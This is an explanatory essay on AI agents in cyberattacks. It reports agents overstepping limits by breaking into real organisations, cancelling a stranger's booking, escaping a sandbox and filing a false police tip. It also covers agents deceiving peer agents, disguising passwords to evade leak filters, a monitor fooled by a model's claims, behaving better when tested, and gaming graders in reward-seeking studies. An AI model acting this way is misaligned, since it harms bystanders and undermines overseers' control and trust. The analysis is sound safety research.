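Before the fall in cost, the clinic had to block 1 − (20,000 ÷ 20,000) = 0% of attempts. It needed no defenses against this gang, since even certain success would only have covered the gang's costs. Now it has to block 1 − (200 ÷ 20,000) = 99%, and it blocks 90%, so it has become profitable to attack even though its systems and data haven't changed. The bank's requirement rises only from 99.5% to 99.995%.

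The example keeps the gain fixed, but if criminals robbed thousands of clinics, the price of stolen medical records would probably fall, and some clinics would improve their defenses. The calculation also applies poorly to spies, who may value a ministry's mail at far more than anyone would pay for it.

### What an intrusion costs now

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made an early and influential version of this argument in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). They wrote that attackers could target one valuable victim in depth or millions of ordinary ones broadly, but almost never both. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less to write than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so obscure programs were rarely worth attacking. They expected language models to change that and to let criminals tailor each attack to its victim.

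In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues searched for passwords in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 for $1.50. A language model found over 600, with fewer false alarms, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, which is still under a dollar per employee. The researchers still thought all their attacks were probably too expensive to be profitable "for now", but expected falling prices to change that.

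Cost figures for real attacks have since appeared. In October 2026, the security company NorForge described a Chinese-speaking hacker, apparently working alone, whose agents had attacked more than 1,200 websites and broken into those of over 100 companies. Colliander (2026), in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag*, reports that the campaign mainly targeted online shops in four countries and began on September 25, which means the agents attacked about 50 sites a day. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) puts the cost at roughly $50 per successful intrusion, and Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts it at about $5 per attempt.

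At $5 each, 1,200 attempts cost $6,000, which at $50 per success implies 120 successes. About nine in ten attempts therefore failed, but each was so cheap that the failures hardly mattered. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* predicted this in February 2026, arguing that agents needn't be expert hackers if each attempt is cheap enough. Laboratory costs are similar. The web-hacking system in *Mako* (2026) used $4.61 of computing for each of its 104 test targets.

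The $50 is an estimate, though, and it probably leaves out the hacker's own time. It also buys access only to a website, and getting from there to a company's money or most valuable data may take much more work. Herley cites an old market price of $100 to $180 for a thousand hacked home computers, or less than 20 cents each. Spending $50 to break into one would be a poor investment unless an agent can find something much more valuable on it than criminals used to.

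### What agents gain by working together

A thousand agents that never communicate make a thousand separate attempts. If they share what they find, each can start from the best position any of them has reached.

Suppose breaking into a network takes three steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of completing each step. An agent working alone has a 0.1% chance of completing all three. With 100 such agents, the chance that at least one gets through is:

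1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10%

Now suppose that whenever one agent completes a step, it tells the others how, and they all go on to the next. At each step, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^100, or more than 99.99%. The chance of getting through all three is:

(1 − 0.9^100)³ ≈ 99.99%

The agents succeed in the second case because no single agent has to be lucky three times in a row, not because they are more skilled. The real improvement would be smaller, since the calculation assumes that the agents' failures are unrelated.

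Attackers already use this mechanism. Anthropic reports that the Russian-speaking criminal who attacked AI companies found one route that worked and repeated it on all of them, with slight changes for each target. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*, the operator behind the attacks on print-management servers similarly tested the intrusion in a private lab before using hundreds of agents to carry it out. Of the 440 compromised servers, 204 belonged to educational organizations, which are seldom lucrative targets.

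Agents can also divide the work. A Chinese-speaking espionage team that Anthropic investigated used a lead agent to break a job into parts and assign them to many other agents, which worked at the same time. The team's system saved target lists, stolen credentials and progress notes, so a later session could continue where an earlier one had stopped.

Recorded failures are useful too, because an agent that reads that one approach doesn't work can spend its time on another. Some of the July agents gave up their own tasks to test ideas for the others. A human gang could do the same, but its members would want to be paid for time spent on failed attempts.

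Cooperation between agents has risks. A false report can send every agent in the wrong direction, and a shared record is valuable to investigators who find it. NorForge discovered the October campaign because the control panels for the hacker's agents were open to anyone on the internet.

### Comparing agents with worms

Hackers attacked computers on a large scale long before AI by writing worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released one that infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of those on the internet. Morris hadn't meant to disable them, but the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they were too slow to use.

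NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, entered Ukrainian companies in June 2017 through an update to accounting software. It then spread around the world and caused more than $10 billion in damage. Some of its victims were Russian companies, so it probably spread further than the attackers wanted.

Neither worm chose its victims. Each performed the same steps on every machine it reached, so each additional victim took almost no extra effort, but the worms couldn't adapt. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so fixing the flaws they use is enough to interrupt their spread. An agent that finds one flaw fixed can look for another. It can also work out which of its victims hold anything valuable, which NotPetya could not do.

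Guan and colleagues tested this by building a worm around a small open-weight model and releasing it in an isolated network of 33 machines. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training had ended.

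The worm spread slowly. It took a week to reach about 20 computers, although only 33 were available, whereas the 2017 worm WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands within days. The researchers had also filled the network with common weaknesses and made no attempt to hide the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that ordinary measures, such as dividing a network into separate parts, canceling stolen credentials and installing fixes, would still block the worm's routes. The experiment is good evidence that a worm can adapt to each machine, but weak evidence that one could cross the internet as WannaCry did.

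An agent's judgment could also make a self-spreading attack less destructive. An operator who wanted to hit only one country could tell the agent to check its location and not spread beyond that country. This would work only if the operator cared about bystanders and the agent followed the instruction for as long as it ran. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company despite instructions to use only their assigned flaws.

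### What still holds attackers back

**Computing.** Agents cost little to run against easy targets and more against hard ones. With $10,000, an attacker could try 2,000 websites at $5 each. The same money would pay for about 60 attempts on a network like AISI's Zero Energy, at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168. CNAS expects the strongest abilities to need more and more computing. It thinks this would hurt defenders most, because they have to protect everything they own while an attacker can concentrate on one part. The growing need for computing should also mean that agents reach badly defended clinics in large numbers well before they reach banks.

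**Access to models.** The best models run on their developers' machines, so a developer that notices an attack can stop every agent on an account at once. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts show that this happens often. But criminals get round bans by stealing other customers' access keys. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, at the owners' expense, switching keys so that the attacks blended in with the owners' own use. An attacker with an open-weight model can't be cut off by a provider, but gives up the best models. Guan and colleagues' worm even ran its model on the machines it had infected. Provider bans are still useful, mainly because they push attackers toward weaker models or force them to keep stealing keys.

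**People.** Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters", but their time is still limited. TechRadar's *We are too busy currently* reports that some attackers have launched so many AI-based attacks that they are too busy to collect the ransoms. Herley had noticed that criminals with stolen bank passwords were similarly short of people willing to move the money. If each of the 100 successful clinic attacks needed two days of a person's time for bargaining and payment, the gang would have 200 days of work to do. Agents could take over some of the bargaining, but moving the money may be harder to automate.

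Defenders have the same shortage, and it can affect them sooner. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) describes a weekend in November when companies were calling for help with AI-enabled attacks and the specialist firms had no capacity left. While a company is waiting for help, even a slow intruder has more time. Attacking many companies at once can therefore make each of them easier to rob, even if the attacker never intended it.

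**Shared weaknesses.** Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to have the same blind spots. A decoy that fools one may fool most of them, and adding a thousand more copies won't help the attacker much. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the related point that once enough agents depend on a common base, the base becomes worth attacking even if it is very well defended. By the same reasoning, defenders could study the few models that most criminals' agents run on.

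However, copies don't all fail together. Mythos Preview completed AISI's cyber ranges in some attempts but not others, so identical copies got different results on the same network. Repeating an attempt helps when failure is partly bad luck, but not when the model lacks an ability the task requires. An attacker can partly make up for missing abilities by using models from several developers, but then has to keep access to all of them.

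## Other intrusions that nobody asked for

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test with their restraints off, and hundreds of them were sharing what they found. On August 10, ABC News in Australia reported an unrequested intrusion outside such a test, which began with a man who wanted a place in a fitness class. This suggests that the problem extends beyond the few companies that run hacking tests.

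### A place in a full class

The man, Andrew, had asked his AI assistant to book a class that was sold out. Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) identifies the assistant as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program, and Willison (2026) says it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the agent found a security flaw in the gym's booking system and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The agent discovered that one customer could cancel another's place, tried this on the stranger at the top of the list, and told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third.

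ACS's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't. The stranger lost first place on the list so that Andrew could move up one position. The case became public because the agent told Andrew what it had done and he told ABC News. He works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, so he isn't a disinterested witness, but he did have the agent's messages.

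A day later, ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, described the case as specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user meant. ASD advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review and approve what they do. Review would have helped Andrew if the agent had asked him before canceling a stranger's place, but limiting it to low-risk tasks wouldn't have, since few tasks look less risky than booking a gym class. The task also had no obvious honest solution, because the agent could only wait for someone to drop out or ask the gym for a favor.

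### Real targets in Anthropic's hacking tests

OpenAI's admission on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, which its first search had missed.

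In each incident, Claude was asked to hack into a fictional company's network and retrieve a flag, but it attacked other organizations that nobody had asked it to hack. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which Irregular had built, was connected to the internet by mistake. Claude didn't have to break out of the environment, as OpenAI's agents did.

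| Model | What it attacked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | It copied credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anyone who installed a malicious software package it had published | The package ran on 15 systems, and Claude used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
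| An internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It broke in with basic techniques, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organizations, after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident in the same depth |

Mythos 5 persisted through several obstacles to publish its package. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, and when they all failed, it looked for a different email provider. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it went on to publish the package, which was public for about an hour.

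The research model decided to stop, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it kept attacking in most runs.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup and said Claude had believed it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were also reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing. The later judgment deserves more weight because Anthropic had by then rerun the transcripts with altered evidence instead of relying on what the models had written about themselves.

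Claude Mythos Preview's escape from its sandbox is better known than any of these incidents, but only part of it was unrequested. The system card, a report Anthropic published with the model in April 2026, describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version to get out of its sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. It also posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

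### Forms, fees and a false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behavior, some of it on websites run by US government agencies. Claude had intruded without being asked when it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and when it got past a token or a fee to reach data. It had also submitted sensitive forms on real websites and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. These were not intrusions, because the forms were open to anyone and the limits were on Claude itself. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, and withheld most of the details to avoid exposing weaknesses in other organizations' systems.

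Two of the cases became public in more detail. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that Claude obtained a token for a dashboard whose data is normally sold. It took total vote counts, which were publicly available anyway, and didn't touch voter registration records. This resembles the invented case of Marlowe Freight, in which an agent compiling a price table got past a customer login.

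In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), this happened on July 18, when the model was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip went to the site's spam, so the police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The department replied that these cases involve grieving families, and that technology companies must keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

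Anthropic attributes most of the behavior in its October report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit that description, because nothing was stopping Claude from completing its task. Claude was told to do something with the page, and the page had a form. Much of the blame belongs to whoever designed a test that sent an agent to random live websites and told it to use them. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since shut off web access in all its internal tests.

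### How rare these cases are

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs, and six of them involved a break-in:

141,006 runs ÷ 6 break-ins ≈ 23,500 runs per break-in

The second search covered about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no incidents as bad as the four already known. Milder misbehavior also looks rare. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its individual outputs. That would still allow up to 10,000 cases in every 100 million outputs, though most would probably be far less serious than a break-in.

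These averages include many runs in which Claude had no reason to attack an outsider. Anthropic also simulated the situations that had led to trouble, such as a hacking task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. In these simulations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, misbehaved about 30% of the time. So unrequested intrusions can be very rare overall but common among agents that are stuck. OpenAI's experience also suggests this, since its agents used their message board mostly for tasks that no model had solved.

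The number of known cases is also certainly lower than the real number, because victims seldom notice. When Anthropic contacted the organizations in its first three incidents, neither of the two it could reach had detected anything, and the Philadelphia police hadn't noticed their false tip either. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own transcripts, and only after another company's scandal gave it a reason to look. Someone running a personal assistant like Andrew's has no team to do that. The "dozens of AI breaches" that Axios wrote of in August aren't a count of real victims, because many of them took place in controlled tests.

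### Office agents at an invented company

Researchers can test how agents behave by deliberately putting them in difficult positions. For *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, the firm Irregular built a working network for a fictional company called MegaCorp and gave AI agents ordinary office jobs there.

In the first test, an employee asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted document on the company's internal wiki. A lead agent passed the request to an analyst agent, which reported that it didn't have permission to open the document. The lead agent wouldn't accept this, and in some runs it falsely claimed that the board of directors was furious and ordered the analyst to use every exploit it could. The analyst then found a flaw in the wiki's software, gave itself administrator access and fetched the document.

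The second test involved an agent that saved files to a backup server. A user asked it to download a file that was in fact malware, and the server's security software blocked the download. The agent came across an administrator's password, used it to turn off the security software, and downloaded the file. In the third test, a user asked two agents to write a social media post that included login details from an internal document. One agent talked the other out of refusing, and they disguised the password so that the company's leak filter didn't recognize it.

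In its summary, Irregular says that agents behaved offensively in "a meaningful fraction of runs". The full report doesn't give the fraction or the number of runs, and it identifies the models only as public ones from leading developers. It does say that the backup agent was very likely to give up when blocked, and that in most runs of the third test the agents refused to post the password. The experiments show that commercial models can do these things, but not how often they do or whether some models are much worse than others.

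### Whether the instructions caused the hacking

Irregular's written instructions never mentioned hacking, but they pushed the agents hard. Irregular told the lead agent "Do not take no for an answer!" and to have the analysts work creatively around any obstacle. It told the backup agent not to accept errors for any reason. Irregular says that developers often write such lines because they help agents finish their work. It lists them as one of four likely causes of the hacking, along with unrestricted tools, error messages that hint at a security problem, and agents that spur each other on.

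Irregular doesn't report running the same tests with calmer instructions, so its results don't show how much the wording mattered. That comparison would have been easy to make and more useful than a third scenario. If pushy instructions are the main cause, companies could fix much of the problem by rewriting them, though Irregular warns that telling an agent to be "creative but not malicious" isn't a reliable solution.

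The summary's claim that nobody asked for the hacking is also too strong. A malicious user started the second and third tests, and in the third asked for the login details and falsely said that management had approved. The agents chose how to get past the company's defenses, but a person wanted the harm. Only the first test shows an intrusion that was unrequested from start to finish, and even there the analyst was following another agent's order to hack.

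The network was artificial too, and Irregular had planted the weaknesses that the agents found, including the flaw in the wiki and the password left in a file. Real companies often make both mistakes, so the scenarios are plausible. But an agent that kept looking was bound to find a weakness, as in AISI's early cyber ranges, which also had planted routes.

Other evidence suggests that pressure makes models more likely to misbehave, but that they can also misbehave without it. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that when Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective", the model seemed more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive others. The same model later ran Andrew's assistant, and none of his reported requests applied similar pressure, although the assistant's standing instructions may have contributed.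 *The Missing Boundary* had also found that agents overstepped their limits on tasks they could have finished legitimately.

Irregular also cites two cases outside its own laboratory. In February 2026, according to a Reddit user's post, a coding agent trying to stop a web server ran into a password prompt and found another way to get full control of the machine. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as somebody else's. Both cases look much like the MegaCorp tests, but without the fictional board of directors.

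### Models that suspect a test

In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5. The improvement looks large partly because Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests for this kind of behavior. Anthropic is also cautious about applying the results to the real world. A model that recognizes a simulation may behave differently in it than it would elsewhere.

If models behave better when they think someone is checking, tests will make them look safer than they are. This difficulty isn't new. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for extreme scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. The model had remarked so often that it was being tested that Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behavior. Upstox reports that Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations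 when it suspected an evaluation. Anthropic called the effect moderate and thought its other methods made up for it.

The same suspicion can also make a model behave worse. In the simulations based on Anthropic's own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. An agent has a reason to hold back if it expects to be graded on good conduct, but less reason if it thinks its victims are fictional. The 30% figure may therefore overstate what those two models would do to a real company.

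Mythos 5 is harder to excuse in this way. When Anthropic edited the record of the model's real incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that someone might get hurt but still took offensive actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also ran the transcript through one of its newer monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated and raised no alarm.

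### An obstacle, a shortcut and nobody to ask

In nearly all of these cases, the agent ran into an obstacle to finishing its task, such as a full class, a target it couldn't reach, a fee or a restricted page, and got around it without checking with anyone. Axios describes the agents as improvising the means to objectives that people had defined.

Sometimes the agent had nobody to check with. Anthropic's hacking tests ran for 10 to 34 hours without a person taking part, and the early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after failing to abort its task. Irregular told one of its writing agents that it couldn't ask the user questions and must never stop before the post was published. An agent that can't succeed, ask for help or report failure can only keep trying until it runs out of time or finds something forbidden that works. Designers can change this fairly easily. Anthropic thinks Claude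 probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had stated which systems it could attack, and Irregular recommends giving agents explicit conditions for stopping.

Andrew's assistant messaged him after the cancellation, when it could have asked him first. Fixing that means changing how the model behaves, and developers don't want agents that give up easily. In the same week as the gym story, Anthropic announced that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work said he had mostly just told it to "keep going". Trying another idea in mathematics can't hurt anyone, but an agent with internet access may try its next idea on somebody else's server.

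## Whether an agent that hacks unasked is acting for its own reasons

Nobody told Andrew's assistant to cancel a stranger's place in a fitness class, or OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. To say they acted for their own reasons could mean at least four things. An agent that breaks into a company to finish its assignment poses a different problem from one that does so to avoid being switched off, even if both steal the same password.

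An agent's aim here means whatever it keeps working toward when circumstances change. A chess program aims at checkmate in this sense, whether or not it wants anything.

### Four things the phrase can mean

In the invented case of Marlowe Freight, an agent compiling a table of prices broke into Marlowe's customer site. The simplest explanation is that it was trying to complete its assigned task, since it needed the prices and had no other use for the break-in.

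The agent may instead have been after a high score. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. An agent trained this way may learn to work toward whatever it expects a grader to approve, regardless of what the user wants. Such an agent would make up Marlowe's prices if it expected the grader to check only that the table was full, but would break in if it expected the grader to compare the table with the real prices.

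Training can also give an agent an aim that nobody intended and that lasts beyond any single task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a well-known game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A research agent might similarly learn to collect data instead of answering questions. It would deliver the price table and then keep copying other companies' databases.

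Lastly, the agent may have been seeking more access, more computing power, or protection against being switched off. These help with almost any aim, so an agent could pursue them whatever else it was trying to do. Such an agent would keep Marlowe's stolen login after finishing the table because the login might be useful later.

These explanations can overlap. An agent with a goal its developer didn't intend has a reason to gather resources. It may also seek high scores so that the developer has no reason to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking. In terminal reward-seeking, the agent wants the grader's approval for its own sake.

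### Telling the explanations apart

A single break-in is little evidence of its cause, because all four explanations can fit the same log entries. But the explanations predict different behavior when somebody changes the circumstances.

| Reason for the break-in | The operator withdraws the task | The agent learns that the grader rewards staying out | The operator plans a shutdown after the task |
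|---|---|---|---|
| The assigned task | It stops | It may still break in if the task requires it | It doesn't resist |
| A high score | It stops, unless it still expects a grade | It stays out | It doesn't resist |
| A stray aim | It continues if the break-in serves that aim | It changes little, unless good behavior protects the aim | It resists if the aim needs more time |
| Resources and survival | It keeps the access it has gained | It stays out while it expects to be watched | It resists |

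These predictions assume that the agent can't tell it is being tested. An agent protecting a stray aim could pass every test by behaving well until it expected that nobody would check. An agent might also continue a task after losing track of the operator's message withdrawing it, and researchers could mistake this for a stray aim. So they need results from several kinds of test, preferably in settings the agent takes to be real.

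### Why almost any aim could lead to hacking

The idea that an AI might hack to gain resources is older than language models. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, try to break into other machines, copy itself and resist being turned off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called it instrumental convergence. It can be set out in four premises:

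1. The agent has a final goal and chooses actions according to how well they serve it.
2. The agent understands its situation well enough to see which actions would help.
3. For most final goals, the same few things improve the chance of success. Bostrom lists staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and acquiring resources.
4. Nothing in the agent's goal or its surroundings makes these things cost more than they are worth.

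If all four hold, the agent will try to obtain these things whatever its final goal is. Bostrom added that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable agent might not have decent aims. Hacking fits the argument well, because a hacked computer can give the agent computing power, credentials and somewhere else to run.

The most common objection is to the first premise, on the grounds that language models don't pursue goals consistently and two copies of one model may behave differently in the same situation. Defenders of the argument can reply that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that developers are deliberately increasing it by training agents to persist through long tasks. This is a good reply about future agents, but defenders who make it concede that the argument applies only partly to the agents of 2026.

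The length of the task matters too. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that somebody switches an agent off. If its task takes one day, it has a 99% chance of running long enough to finish, so making itself impossible to switch off would gain it one percentage point. If its aim takes a year, the chance is:

0.99^365 ≈ 2.6%

Escaping shutdown would then gain it about 97 percentage points. So an agent has little reason to protect itself if its task takes an afternoon, but a strong reason if it has an unintended goal that lasts years. Even for a short task, though, resources can be worth taking if the agent can't finish without them.

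Another objection is that something useful may still not be worth taking. Most people could use a million dollars but never consider robbing a bank, because they would probably get caught and because they think robbery is wrong. An agent that expected its operator to notice a theft and stop the run might do better to ask for more computing power. This objection weakens as agents get better at hacking, because stealing becomes easier and less risky. The July agents stayed inside Hugging Face for days before anyone removed them.

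Developers can also build respect for other people's property into an agent's goals. Omohundro allowed for this when he described tendencies that appear "unless explicitly counteracted". But it is difficult to do reliably. OpenAI's agents were instructed in writing to use only the assigned flaw, and hundreds of them still got into Hugging Face.

The argument makes it unsurprising that an agent would gather resources, but researchers have to observe what agents do to learn how strong the tendency is in any existing model.

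### What the agents at Hugging Face wrote

The best evidence about the July attack is the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always produce its actions.

The agents knew that they were breaking the rules. METR had an AI model search samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

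A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another had a key that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and left them running on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account, and it obeyed when another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what an agent did.

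In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another that there was no user to notify. Some agents raised the alarm on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

The behavior of the agent that coordinated much of the work comes closest to the test of withdrawing the task. It was looking for a connection from Hugging Face's network to the server holding its own target, so that it could swap in an easier one. The agents it sent to look found no connection, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack. The task and score explanations predict this, since an agent after resources would have had good reason to stay. But its transcript ended shortly afterward, so it may have run out of time.

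### Agents that gave up their own chances

The agents' willingness to fail for one another is harder to explain. Some ran experiments that could permanently disable their own targets or crash their own runs. One was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it did. Another was reluctant to give up its remaining time, and a fellow agent pressed it to keep an earlier promise because the results would "save hundreds".

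An agent working only for its own score shouldn't make these sacrifices, but they were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers had already seen their flag by forbidden means and expected the scorer to fail them for it. One that still had a very large budget decided that "our own utility" was perhaps near zero already, so giving up was rational. Others had more to lose, and the agent that first suggested setting scripts to report on the scorer deleted its own script minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

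Still, some agents helped when they expected nothing in return. They left scripts that would send information to the board after they had submitted and stopped running, and noted that the results would be useless to them. A general tendency to help other agents is the best candidate in the record for an unintended aim, because nobody at OpenAI had meant agents on separate tasks to help each other. But a more ordinary explanation is that OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents and, as METR points out, agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions.

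The volunteers are also evidence against a drive to survive. An agent that valued its own survival wouldn't agree to an experiment likely to end it, at least if surviving could still serve its aims.

The evidence on resources is more mixed. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR roughly classified, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials and 44 in exploring any opportunities that came up. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers. One agent decided it could try some cloud credentials to see what they opened, because nobody on the board had prohibited it. The agents were gathering resources, often before they knew how they would use them. But they were all trying to get past the same scorer, and access to more systems would plausibly help with that.

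### What training had rewarded

OpenAI examined the training of the models involved to find the origin of this behavior, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for going beyond their limits. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, got access to the hidden program and copied it exactly, and the grader rewarded the copy. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine to change the time.

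Cheating became more common across the training runs behind the attack. Most of it was mild, such as finding an answer on a public website. In one run, agents also probed their surroundings for unintended access more often as training went on, especially when their proper tools were missing or broken. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents hardly changed, but serious cases, such as passing each other data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned to communicate this way from legitimate training in teamwork, then did it where nobody had set up a team.

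A rise during training could come from the models' growing capability rather than from the rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes a controlled experiment using four games with deliberate loopholes. Models often learned to exploit these for reward, although nobody had told them to. Together with OpenAI's two examples, this result makes it very likely that training taught the July agents some of what they did.

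What it taught them is less clear. Training reinforces an action but doesn't show why the agent took it. The agent that broke into the hidden program may have learned to finish a task by any available route, to do whatever satisfies the grader, or to look for access wherever it is. All three lessons lead to the same behavior in that exercise but different behavior elsewhere.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

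Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies AI deception, found a way to separate these lessons. A model that cares about the user behaves the same as one that cares about the grader whenever the user and grader want the same thing, so the researchers made models believe that the user and grader wanted different things.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are reversed. Both copies then received a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If a model ignores its grader, the two copies should break the promise about equally often. The researchers ran this experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, all without safety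 training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it thought the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in trivial matters, such as choosing between two equivalent ways to write a piece of code. The models sided with the grader more as training went on, on average across 14 coding tests. How they chose between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for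 the unmodified model.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce models that try to satisfy the grader, but weaker evidence about the July agents, which ran on other models, and about public products, which get safety training. The effect also may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that it did not appear when the study was repeated on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was one person's course project, so it doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that the outcome depends on how a developer trains its model.

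One reason might be the variety of the training. Suppose a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, each with its own trick for scoring well. Training reinforces each trick on only one kind of task, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader wants" on all thousand. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at first. Each time the starting probability falls by a constant factor, the variety needed grows by a constant factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a more general framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tests it on real models. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work on every task, such as seeking reward. This is uncomfortable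 for developers, who vary the training because they want agents that can handle anything.

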